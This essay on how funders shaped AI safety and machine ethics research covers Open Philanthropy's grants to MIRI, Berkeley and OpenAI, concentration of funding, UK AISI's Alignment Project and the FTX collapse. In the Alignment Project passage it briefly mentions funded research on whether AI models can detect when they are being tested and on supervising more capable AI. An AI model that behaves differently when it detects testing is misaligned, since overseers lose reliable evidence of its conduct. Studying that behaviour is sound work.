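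Soares's position was coherent, but it required more confidence in MIRI's choice of problems than the papers could justify. He attributed that choice partly to mathematical intuitions that were very hard to explain.

### What MIRI predicted

Before the review, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict what the reviewers would say. For each paper, Soares estimated the chances that an outside reviewer would rate it good, "meh" or bad.

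| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressive |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | Unimpressive |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |

Soares's predictions were fairly accurate, except that the paper on proofs did better than he expected. He had also told Beckstead that he considered the first two papers a single result, and that outsiders would probably be more impressed by a paper on game theory, which was not among the five.

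MIRI also made the stronger prediction that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to understand the work. If that was right, the reviews gave Open Philanthropy very little evidence about the work's value. For example, suppose reviewers dismiss 80 per cent of valuable papers in a field and 90 per cent of worthless ones. A funder who initially thinks a paper is equally likely to be valuable or worthless should still give it about a 47 per cent chance of being valuable after a dismissive review.

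This defence would protect a failing research programme just as well. Open Philanthropy recorded the prediction but saw no compelling alternative to the review, other than the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

### Why MIRI got $500,000

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, at a time when MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest to date and acknowledged that the published reviews were "generally negative".

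Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money did not depend on the papers. Open Philanthropy thought its assessment might be wrong. It wanted more people working on AI risk, with a wider range of approaches, and thought some of them should concentrate on how standard methods could fail. MIRI had also announced in May 2016 that it would start a second research programme, closer to machine learning, which might go better than the first.

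The advisers and staff also generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having written about the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did. Part of the money was compensation for the time that MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. An NSF reviewer would have had trouble justifying a grant on these grounds, because NSF reviewers were asked to judge proposed projects.

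Besides its reservations about MIRI's research, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It also worried that only one member of MIRI's staff had much practical experience with machine learning.

The staff thought they could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose the figure they felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". They expected to renew the grant after a year, but not after two or three years without a stronger case for the research or some other new achievement.

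### The renewal in 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years for general support, aiming to provide about half of MIRI's budget. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, close to the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected the year before.

According to Open Philanthropy, the main change was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. Nobody as qualified had been so enthusiastic about MIRI's work before. Most of the advice still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

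Open Philanthropy more than doubled MIRI's yearly funding because of one review, which a panel that averaged its reviewers' scores would probably not have done. Its hits-based approach made this reasonable, since a grant with a small chance of a very large benefit needs only a credible case that the chance exists. But a funder who consults enough people will usually find an admirer for almost any project. Open Philanthropy reduced this risk by looking for someone with an unusual combination of qualifications, and said that it wouldn't generally make such a grant because of one review alone.

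Open Philanthropy had also made several more AI grants by then, and it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It later gave MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

### A centre at Berkeley

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell. This was 11 times what it gave MIRI that year. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes conversations with Russell but no comparable review of his papers.

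Open Philanthropy relied on Russell's position as well as his ideas. He had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks and had a good reputation throughout the field. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on the risks it cared about. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety a recognised part of computer science and attract more researchers to it.

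Russell's collaborators were seven professors of computer science or psychology at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. One of the centre's likely topics was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. Suppose a household robot sees someone close the bedroom door every evening before making a phone call. It might infer that the person values privacy, or only that the hall is noisy, and researchers have to find ways for it to tell which is true. Russell's group also planned to study goals that depend on vague words such as "health", and how to learn the values of people who are inconsistent.

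Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had also applied to NSF for $7 million to $10 million. A professor of his standing could plausibly compete for public money that MIRI would have struggled to get. But he had already committed most of his existing funds, and Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce a centre without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for NSF's decision, so its money probably determined whether the centre opened then.

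Open Philanthropy's staff recorded a 50 per cent chance that after two years Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021. The renewal was for $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

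### OpenAI and a seat on the board

OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a non-profit, was trying to build advanced AI as well as make it safe. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was much larger than its grants to MIRI and Berkeley.

| Grant | Total | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 | 1 | $500,000 |
| Berkeley, 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 | $1.1 million |
| OpenAI, 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 | $10 million |
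| MIRI, 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 | $1.25 million |

OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $30 million in general support and a board seat for Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the work the money would fund.

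Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to influence the outcome far more than any group that worked only on risk. It also reasoned that a funder with a role inside OpenAI could respond to events that nobody could yet predict. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because some discoveries might be too dangerous to share, but by 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement.

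The grant page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties affected more than appearances, because Open Philanthropy said it relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most suitable laboratories for a partnership. It also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, and many people with no ties to OpenAI would also have listed it. But the ties made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the size and terms of the grant came from analysis or friendship, and disclosing them did not resolve that doubt.

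Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would matter. It is much less clear whether the grant made OpenAI safer, and some critics think it mainly helped a company speed up dangerous technology. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had talked to Karnofsky judged that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, but would most likely have had to raise its next round of money, and create its for-profit arm, before 2019. Another participant asked whether OpenAI would have achieved enough by then to attract a large investor such as Microsoft. Nobody can settle this now, but a grant of $10 million a year probably gave OpenAI more time.

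### One funder's share of the field

AI risk research was still small in 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists Musk's $10 million gift, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (each with a budget of about $1 million a year), and a couple of newer groups. By October 2016 Open Philanthropy had given the cause about $7.5 million, according to an article excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

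These numbers don't give a reliable share for the whole field, because the Berkeley grant alone covered five years. Open Philanthropy's share of particular budgets is better evidence. Open Philanthropy aimed to provide about half of MIRI's income from 2017. When explaining the OpenAI grant, it said that it often hesitated to provide too much of an organisation's funding, and that it was less comfortable with its share at its other AI grantees.

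The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic funders compiled in mid-2026, provides the best estimate for 2025 and 2026. The percentages below come from adding up its figures.

| | Coefficient Giving | All listed funders | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $400 million | About $550 million | Nearly three-quarters |
| 2026 (expected) | $1 billion | About $1.8 billion | A little over half |

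Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because the funders give to one another. The total covers policy work and training as well as alignment research, but leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The expected fall in 2026 depends largely on Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and on OpenAI's foundation, which expected to give about $250 million after giving nothing the year before.

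One funder's large share of the money matters because every funder makes mistakes. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects one in three good proposals. If ten funders of equal size decide independently, the chance that all of them reject a particular good proposal is (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000. If only one funder can afford the project, the chance is 1 in 3. Real funders read the same papers and ask the same advisers, so their mistakes overlap and the true difference is smaller. Ten funders also give a harmful project ten chances of support. Even so, an alignment researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down had few other places to apply for a large grant.

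The funder broadly accepts this concern. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes it and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and says that the two have blind spots other funders could correct. As an example, it says that technical safety research became more useful as AI improved, but Open Philanthropy was slow to respond and was still catching up in 2025. Open Philanthropy was glad that the smaller, independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of this work.

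Berger and Oehlsen, who wrote for Open Philanthropy, say it tries to support experts who disagree with it and with one another. It has funded a group that found AI language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens. It has also funded a group at the research organisation RAND that found the models of the time didn't substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. In an essay contest, it gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk. Supporting people who disagree with it makes grantees less likely to just repeat its opinions, though its staff still choose which critics to fund.

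Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, partly to show that it wanted to work with many donors. Across all its causes, it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time it changed its name. Many of its leading AI safety grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. A group that limits Good Ventures to half of its budget must raise at least as much from other donors as it accepts from Good Ventures.

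## How far the money shaped the research questions

Grantees who limit how much money they take from any one funder presumably worry that its opinions will influence their work. In the seven cases from 2000 to 2020, funders seem to have had more influence on the settings researchers studied and what they had to produce than on the basic questions they asked.

### The sums compared

The table shows one main award, or one year's income, from each case. "Time horizon" is roughly when the machines under study might exist.

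| Funder and recipient | Amount | Yearly average | Who chose the topic | Setting | Time horizon | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF to Hartford, 2005–2006 | $110,631 | $55,000 | The researchers | Medical care and everyday choices | Present | Two prototypes, a paper, a website and a symposium |
| Army to Arkin, 2006–2009 | About $300,000 | $100,000 | Arkin | Battlefield | Near future | Survey, design and tested prototype |
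| Navy to Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer, from 2014 | $7.5 million | $1.5 million | Navy programme officer | Battlefield medicine, rescue and hospitals | No date | Basic research and a demonstration |
| Private donors to the Singularity Institute, 2009 | $631,794 | $631,794 | The institute | Superhuman AI | No date | None for most gifts |
| Oxford Martin School to FHI, 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | About £200,000 | Bostrom | Threats to humanity's survival | Decades or longer | Academic research |
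| Musk and Open Philanthropy to 37 winners, from 2015 | $6.5–7 million | $2.2–2.3 million | Applicants, within FLI's call | Anything from self-driving cars to superhuman AI | Present to distant | A stated project and yearly reports |
| Open Philanthropy to MIRI, 2017–2020 | $3.75 million | $1.25 million | MIRI | Reasoning by very capable AI | Possibly within 20 years | None set in advance |

The Singularity Institute's income in 2009 was about 11 times the yearly value of the NSF grant and six times that of the Army award. By the middle of the next decade, the difference had almost disappeared. The Navy was paying $1.5 million a year for research on moral competence, and MIRI's total income in 2015 was about $1.6 million.

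These figures are hard to compare directly, mainly because some cover a project and others a whole organisation. The Andersons and Arkin already had university salaries. The Army's money went mainly to part-time students, whereas donations to the Singularity Institute had to pay all its staff. Much of the institute's income also went to things other than AI research. In 2009 it lost more to theft than NSF paid for the Hartford project, and in early 2011 its highest-paid employee was writing books about rationality.

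The gap is smaller when measured by number of people. The Army project employed the equivalent of roughly two people full time. In early 2011 the Singularity Institute had about four people writing AI-related papers, as well as its visiting fellows.

Universities also take overheads out of a grant. If Georgia Tech kept $30,000 of each year's $100,000, for example, Arkin's team would have had $70,000 to spend. Inflation matters less, because American prices rose by about a tenth between 2005 and 2009, so NSF's $55,000 would be about $61,000 in 2009 prices.

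### Signs of steering in each case

A funder is more likely to have steered researchers if the researchers had no interest in the idea before they received the money, if the funder chose the topic, and if the researchers' work changed when they changed funders.

The Andersons and Arkin wrote their own proposals, based on ideas they already had. NSF kept funding the Andersons, who stayed with medicine and elder care, so nobody can tell how a different funder would have affected their work. When Arkin switched to NSF funding, he adapted his ethical architecture from armed robots to the care of people with Parkinson's disease, but he may have gone to NSF because he already wanted to work on health care.

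Wendell Wallach had co-written a general book on moral machines before he advised on military robots with Navy funding. He later used a grant from the Future of Life Institute to return to a broader subject and bring together researchers from separate fields.

The Navy's call for research on moral cognition is better evidence that funders shaped the questions, because a programme officer wrote the topic and the winning team's plan followed it closely. But most of the team was already interested in the topic, so the Navy may mainly have brought them together.

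FHI was the AI risk group whose work changed most clearly with its funders. Its staff studied human enhancement for the EU and insurers' models for Amlin.

The Singularity Institute set out to build an AI, spent years on rationality and conferences, and then turned to mathematics. Its main donors, including Thiel, stayed the same throughout, so something other than a change of donors must have caused these shifts. Open Philanthropy later funded MIRI's research programme despite doubting it, so it is hard to argue that the funder had chosen the questions.

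The grant competition Musk funded probably drew more new people into AI risk research than any other funding described here, but most of them applied techniques they already used.

Funders' requirements may also have affected the size of the questions. A researcher who has promised a working prototype within two or three years needs a problem small enough to finish, such as 18 versions of a medical dilemma or a convoy parked beside a hospital. Nobody could promise NSF a tested method for controlling superhuman AI by the end of 2006. The Singularity Institute's donors didn't ask for a prototype, so its staff could spend years on a problem without showing a result. The researchers' preferences may have come first, however, since those who liked small, testable problems had a better chance of winning grants.

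### What the Defense Department asked for

The Navy's call on moral cognition was one of thousands. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined how such calls draw academics into military work. They began with 46,175 solicitations from a public US government database and kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department. Discarding files that weren't PDFs left 7,187 documents, dated from late 2007 to late 2023.

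They used software to search the documents, match calls that the department reissued every year, and sort passages by subject. They then closely read three series of basic research calls: MURI, the programme behind the Navy's award for moral competence; the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowships, for individual professors; and the Minerva Research Initiative, for social scientists.

Widder and colleagues described the relationship between the military and academics as "mutual enlistment". On their account, the military draws academics towards its problems, but academics also influence what the military asks for, because officials write funding calls around techniques that excite researchers.

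Widder and his co-authors found military aims even in calls for basic research. The 2024 call for Vannevar Bush fellows asked for "blue sky" research with no product in mind, but it also required the work to relate to long-term national security needs and said the fellowships would train students for the defence workforce. A professor who reads this has a reason to describe possible military uses, and perhaps to think about them for the first time. Widder and his co-authors argued that the label "basic" lets researchers avoid the moral questions that an openly military project would raise.

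They also noticed a pattern they called the "one small problem" caveat, in which an official praises a technique, points out that it fails under realistic conditions, and offers money to fix the failure. A 2011 MURI call made this case about game theory, which it said describes "emotionless geniuses" better than ordinary people with emotions. The Navy's call on moral cognition was similar in that it offered money to study cases that the rules of war don't settle.

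The evidence that academics influenced the military is at least as strong as the evidence that the military influenced academics. New techniques appeared in MURI calls for proposals shortly after they became prominent among researchers. In 2017 and 2018, officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, and several calls excluded deep learning. A few years later, calls on mathematics, neuroscience and materials included AI.

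A funder's call for proposals could change substantially over time, as the neuroscience topic for the Vannevar Bush fellowships did. In 2016 the topic covered soldiers' sleep loss and emotional resilience, along with devices that connect the brain to a machine and might help people recover from brain injuries. Later versions treated the brain mainly as a source of ideas for AI, and the devices as a way to connect soldiers to AI systems.

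A neuroscientist who followed these calls closely would have had to change subject, but Widder and colleagues can't show that anybody did, because they read the calls and not the research that the department went on to fund. A winner may have relabelled an existing project. Widder and colleagues called their findings indicative and acknowledged that a study of awarded contracts would deepen their work. Their examples also don't show how common the pattern is, because they chose passages to interpret rather than sampling them.

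Their strongest evidence about actual research comes from an earlier study of natural language processing, led by Gururaja. It found that the field's culture changed when the Defense Department stopped funding researchers patiently and began to judge them by benchmarks. The department also has a lot of influence at some universities. It provides 42 per cent of Carnegie Mellon's research funding, for instance, and Gururaja, who worked there, disclosed that military money partly supported him. At a university like that, even a mild preference in the department's funding calls could affect many people's plans.

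### NSF returns with Open Philanthropy's money

If public money by itself pushed researchers towards small, near-term problems, publicly funded alignment research should differ from privately funded alignment research. Governments have now paid for enough of this research to compare the two roughly.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) was a call for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning, with a budget of $20 million over two years. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year of up to $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the planned total.

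NSF said the programme built on goals it shared with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, but it barred their employees from taking part in any proposal. Some of the programme's language would have been familiar to MIRI. NSF wanted to prevent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", and it invited proposals for methods of inspecting the internal logic of trained models.

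The rules also made it harder to relabel ordinary research as safety work, something Open Philanthropy had worried about after the 2015 competition. Applicants had to define safety for their system and explain how they would test it. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy.

NSF announced $10.9 million for the first 11 projects. Researchers at Princeton planned a supervisor that would watch a robot and intervene when necessary. A team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley chose to study how power systems behave in rare emergencies. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to test self-driving software on unusual but realistic situations, then improve it so that the same failure wouldn't recur. Only two of the 11 were mainly about generative AI. One of them, at Harvard, had "Near and Long Term" in its title.

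Open Philanthropy's money paid for very different research depending on who selected the grants. Its own staff funded MIRI's theoretical work on ideal reasoning as well as Russell's centre, while NSF gave much of the money to engineers working on robots, vehicles and control systems. How grants are selected and who applies therefore seem to matter more than whether the money is public or private. The comparison is loose, because AI changed a great deal between 2016 and 2023, and NSF's insistence on rigorous evidence suited engineers who already worked that way.

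### The British Alignment Project

The British government has put more money into the subject through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams with expertise in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and in formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification.

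The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million (about $20 million). In *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy had funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder.

AISI openly intended to steer researchers. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, its staff said they had deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". They invited applications from people who had never considered alignment before. They also sorted their questions by discipline, so that outsiders could find something they knew how to work on:

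- In UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, they wanted to know when people or weaker AI systems can reliably supervise a more capable one.
- In UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, they looked for incentives that would lead AI systems with their own strategies to behave well.
- In UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, they wanted ways to allow for the biases and limited attention of the people whose judgements train AI.

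The agenda also reflected the funder's own interests. UK AISI acknowledged that many of the questions concerned methods of supervising advanced AI because its teams or their collaborators had worked on those methods. It said this emphasis did not mean those questions were more important, and that it would consider other ideas. Applicants might still reasonably have guessed that it favoured the questions it listed.

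The terms gave AISI more control than NSF normally has. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted applicant spent four weeks refining the proposal with a "research sponsor", and a panel independent of the sponsors then judged it. AISI normally pays winners monthly, after they have done the work and reported on agreed milestones. A winner who wanted to follow an unexpected result into another subject would probably need AISI's agreement.

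By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 won funding. Fewer than one in 13 succeeded, compared with about one in eight in Musk's competition.

Some winners were newcomers who brought a technique they already used. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They planned to apply their theory to AI, including the question of what an AI system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein had already helped develop a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. She and Surya Ganguli would test whether it could make training more predictable and, eventually, safer. AISI may have changed what these researchers studied, but they kept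 their existing methods.

With other awards, the fund seems to have selected research questions rather than shaped them. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received money for "Scientist AI", its design for an AI that judges the reliability of information and has little tendency to pursue goals of its own. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, according to UK AISI. The grant to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen will pay five researchers for two years to study whether AI models can detect when somebody is testing them (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

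OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that its money would not influence the selection process. This promise matters because AISI's guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. But OpenAI probably had little chance to affect the first round, since it announced its gift on 19 February 2026, nine days after the ELLIS Institute announced its award.

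The government was in one respect a less dependable funder than Thiel had been. AISI said in February that a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

By then, some of the people who ran the fund were leaving for a privately funded non-profit. Researchers from AISI's alignment team, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, joined members of the research group Timaeus to found Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving was its only funder at the start. The funder promised $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and the need for computing power. The total is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work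 on AI and Biosecurity* calls the grant the funder's largest ever for AI safety. It isn't clear whether the team's departure was related to the missing second round.

The founders wanted a theory that would give people well-founded confidence in an AI system, much as they had wanted at AISI. So far, private money seems to have changed the scale of their plans more than the subject, but their move is recent and the money may still change what they do.

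AISI has also run a smaller Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000. UK AISI's *Grants* says proposals should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is almost exactly the definition of steering, but every applicant has a reason to say their research meets this condition, and AISI would find that very hard to check.

### Training, beliefs and better AI

Professional training may have shaped the research questions more than money did. In Musk's competition, everyone answered the same call, yet the proposals had little in common. Rossi used her models of preferences, Platzer his safety proofs, and Conitzer game theory and voting theory. AISI arranged its agenda by discipline, which suggests that its staff also expected training to shape the research. Training can also explain some of the differences between the two fields. The Hartford team chose medical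 cases partly because ethicists agree more about medicine than about other subjects, a reason that would have applied equally with a different sponsor.

Money's influence on researchers' beliefs about the future of AI is harder to judge, because donors held those beliefs too. If the same essay convinced a programmer and an investor that superhuman AI could be disastrous, and the investor then paid the programmer to work on the problem, an outsider might wrongly conclude that the investor had bought the research. Tallinn gave after he failed to find a good rebuttal of the Singularity Institute's ideas, and Karnofsky recommended large grants only after his own views had changed. Thiel, by contrast, apparently didn't share the institute's fears, but he paid for its work for years, and its staff kept their beliefs.

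Progress in AI also changed several funders' questions at about the same time. The Defense Department went from ruling out deep learning to treating AI as part of nearly everything. NSF added generative AI to a safety programme, and Open Philanthropy found technical safety research more useful than before. Each could have responded to the progress without following another funder's example.

Rejected applicants' later work would show the money's influence better than the winners' work does. FLI turned down about 260 applicants in 2015, and AISI turned down more than 700 a decade later. If most of them carried on with the research they had proposed, the funders were mainly selecting researchers who would have done the work anyway, but if most went back to their old subjects, the winners would probably have done the same without the money.

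## How the money affected each field's standing

Taking a grant also affected how others regarded the researchers. Scientists, government officials and the public judge a field by different things, so the same money could help a researcher's standing with one group and hurt it with another. Critics have often said that funders damaged a field's reputation, but it is harder to find cases where people stopped publishing, hiring or consulting its researchers because of who paid them.

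### What agency grants did for machine ethics

The Andersons, Arkin and Malle already had university posts, so they didn't need grants to be taken seriously as academics. Government money helped them produce work for conferences that other computer scientists attended, and one of Malle and Scheutz's papers won a prize. But agency support didn't guarantee attention, and in 2012 the leading AI textbook still left out machine ethics. Defence officials considered the field's ideas, though a Defense Science Board task force dismissed Arkin's approach.

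Military money probably hurt the field's standing more with the public. When the Navy paid for research on moral competence in 2014, the universities talked mostly about medics, hospitals and earthquake rescue. Reason's *The Problem of Military Robot Ethics* focused more on attack drones. It noted that the military did not allow fully autonomous machines to use lethal force, but also included the line "Killer robots! Coming soon to a government near you." Its main argument was that nobody could program the ethics of war, because people can't agree even about targeted killing by drones under human control. That objection has little to do with a hospital robot deciding whether to give a patient morphine. If a health agency had paid for the same research, journalists would probably have asked about medical decisions like that one.

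One article shows how a journalist presented a grant, but it doesn't show how many readers came to distrust the researchers. Arkin's survey found wide opposition to robots that kill, but he didn't ask respondents about the people who study them. Other funders and scientists don't seem to have shunned researchers who took military money. NSF later funded Arkin, and the Future of Life Institute funded Wallach and Asaro after they worked on Cal Poly's report for the Navy.

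### Refusing military money

Arkin's critics objected to research on autonomous weapons, while Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, refused military money for any purpose. According to Trinity News, he made this decision after finishing his doctorate in the late 1970s, when the only funding he was offered was connected with smart cruise missiles. He turned it down and waited for a civilian funder.

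Kuipers acknowledged that military agencies also pay for "virtuous research", but he refused that money too. He called his refusal "a testimony", which has to be "clear and visible to be useful". Suppose a roboticist turns down a Navy grant for missile guidance but accepts one for a self-driving wheelchair. Her choice may be right, but students who see the Navy's name on her papers won't know that she turned down the missile grant. They can easily see a complete refusal, and can copy it without deciding which projects are harmless.

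An astrophysicist interviewed in Columbia Magazine's *Star Wars* offered a common defence of mixing science with military money. The astrophysicist said that most in the field would not work on something with a direct use in war, but that once they publish in an open journal, the military can take what it likes. They use military inventions in return, and so are "curiously complicit". This is a good reason to doubt that refusing military money keeps knowledge from the armed forces. But Kuipers was trying to influence other scientists, and he could do that whether or not the military used his papers.

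The strongest reply to Kuipers is that armed forces will build autonomous weapons anyway, so people who understand both robots and ethics should help restrain them. Arkin and the Cal Poly researchers reasoned roughly this way. If every cautious researcher refuses, the grants will go to people who worry less, and the weapons may have fewer limits. Researchers who refuse also lose the chance to learn what the military is planning.

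This reply holds only if the researchers have some effect on the weapons, and the Army made little visible use of Arkin's governor. It also assumes that no treaty will stop the weapons, which is why Sharkey thought such research could do harm. The effect of Kuipers's refusal is just as hard to assess, because his testimony may influence people who never mention it. A field probably benefits from some researchers who know military systems from the inside and others whose independence nobody can question.

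### Private donors and academic scientists

Private donors paid for AI risk research that agencies would have been unlikely to fund. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that even recently, US federal agencies have had a "limited appetite" for alignment research, so most organisations in the field have turned to donors who fear advanced AI. These donors often don't require academic publication, which suits researchers who want to work quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in frontier AI are like three years elsewhere.

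David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to the suspicion people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Both researchers know academia well, so this is fairly good evidence that the field had low standing there. It is weaker evidence that money was the reason, because the Singularity Institute already had few impressive endorsements in 2012, several years before Open Philanthropy made its first grants for AI safety. Academics could have objected to the ideas themselves, or to the field's use of fan fiction to recruit people.

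Private money made it easier for alignment research to stay separate from academia. Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong. The more selective Alignment Forum admits people whom existing members trust, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. In 2023 Krueger listed reasons that researchers outside universities had given him for avoiding academic venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. An NSF review panel would be unlikely to accept these reasons from a professor seeking another grant, but a donor who reads LessWrong might.

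Researchers reasonably reply that the field worked almost alone for nearly a decade, so its members were bound to know one another. They add that close contact lets them share results quickly, while peer review in computer science is slow and often poor, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT write their reviews.

Academic interest has also grown while the donors have stayed. Saphra called AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Donors close to effective altruism fund MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, yet applications to it rose about twentyfold in three years. The donors' money evidently hasn't put off young researchers, though they may care more about finding a job than about the field's reputation.

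### The collapse of FTX

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed large sums to effective altruist causes through the FTX Future Fund. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. Grantees who had hired people or made plans based on promised grants had to look for other money. Those who had already been paid might have to return the money, even if they had spent it on salaries, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover gifts it made before it failed.

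Some grantees had only a slight connection with effective altruism. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that they included computer science professors who used the money to take a term off teaching and do research. She said they treated it as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideological project behind it. If they had, they would have learned about effective altruism, but probably not about the fraud at FTX, which the company's professional investors also missed.

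FTX's collapse hurt effective altruism's reputation. A year later, Politico described the movement as one made famous by FTX's "disgraced" founder. But there is little sign that AI risk researchers lost influence. In 2022 Ahmed had wondered whether the community would still exist in a year. By 2024 she thought it was "bigger than ever".

### A study of the AI safety community

Ahmed began studying AI safety in 2022 because she expected Bankman-Fried's money to give a small, close community much more influence. In 2024, she and four colleagues from Princeton published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal First Monday. They asked how people in AI safety form and maintain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

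*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography, the close observation of how a group behaves. They looked at four kinds of activity:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions

To illustrate how these fit together, Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, and follows forum debates about how to do the most good. She then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Eventually she realises that the community that shaped her main decisions is also influencing governments and the press.

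They concluded that the community's social life and research reinforce each other, and that its members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations keep its ideas in public debate. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that Ahmed made a similar point at a Stanford workshop, where she said shared ideology made the community good at recruiting people and spreading information. But a group that relies heavily on trust and reputation may stop noticing ideas from outside.

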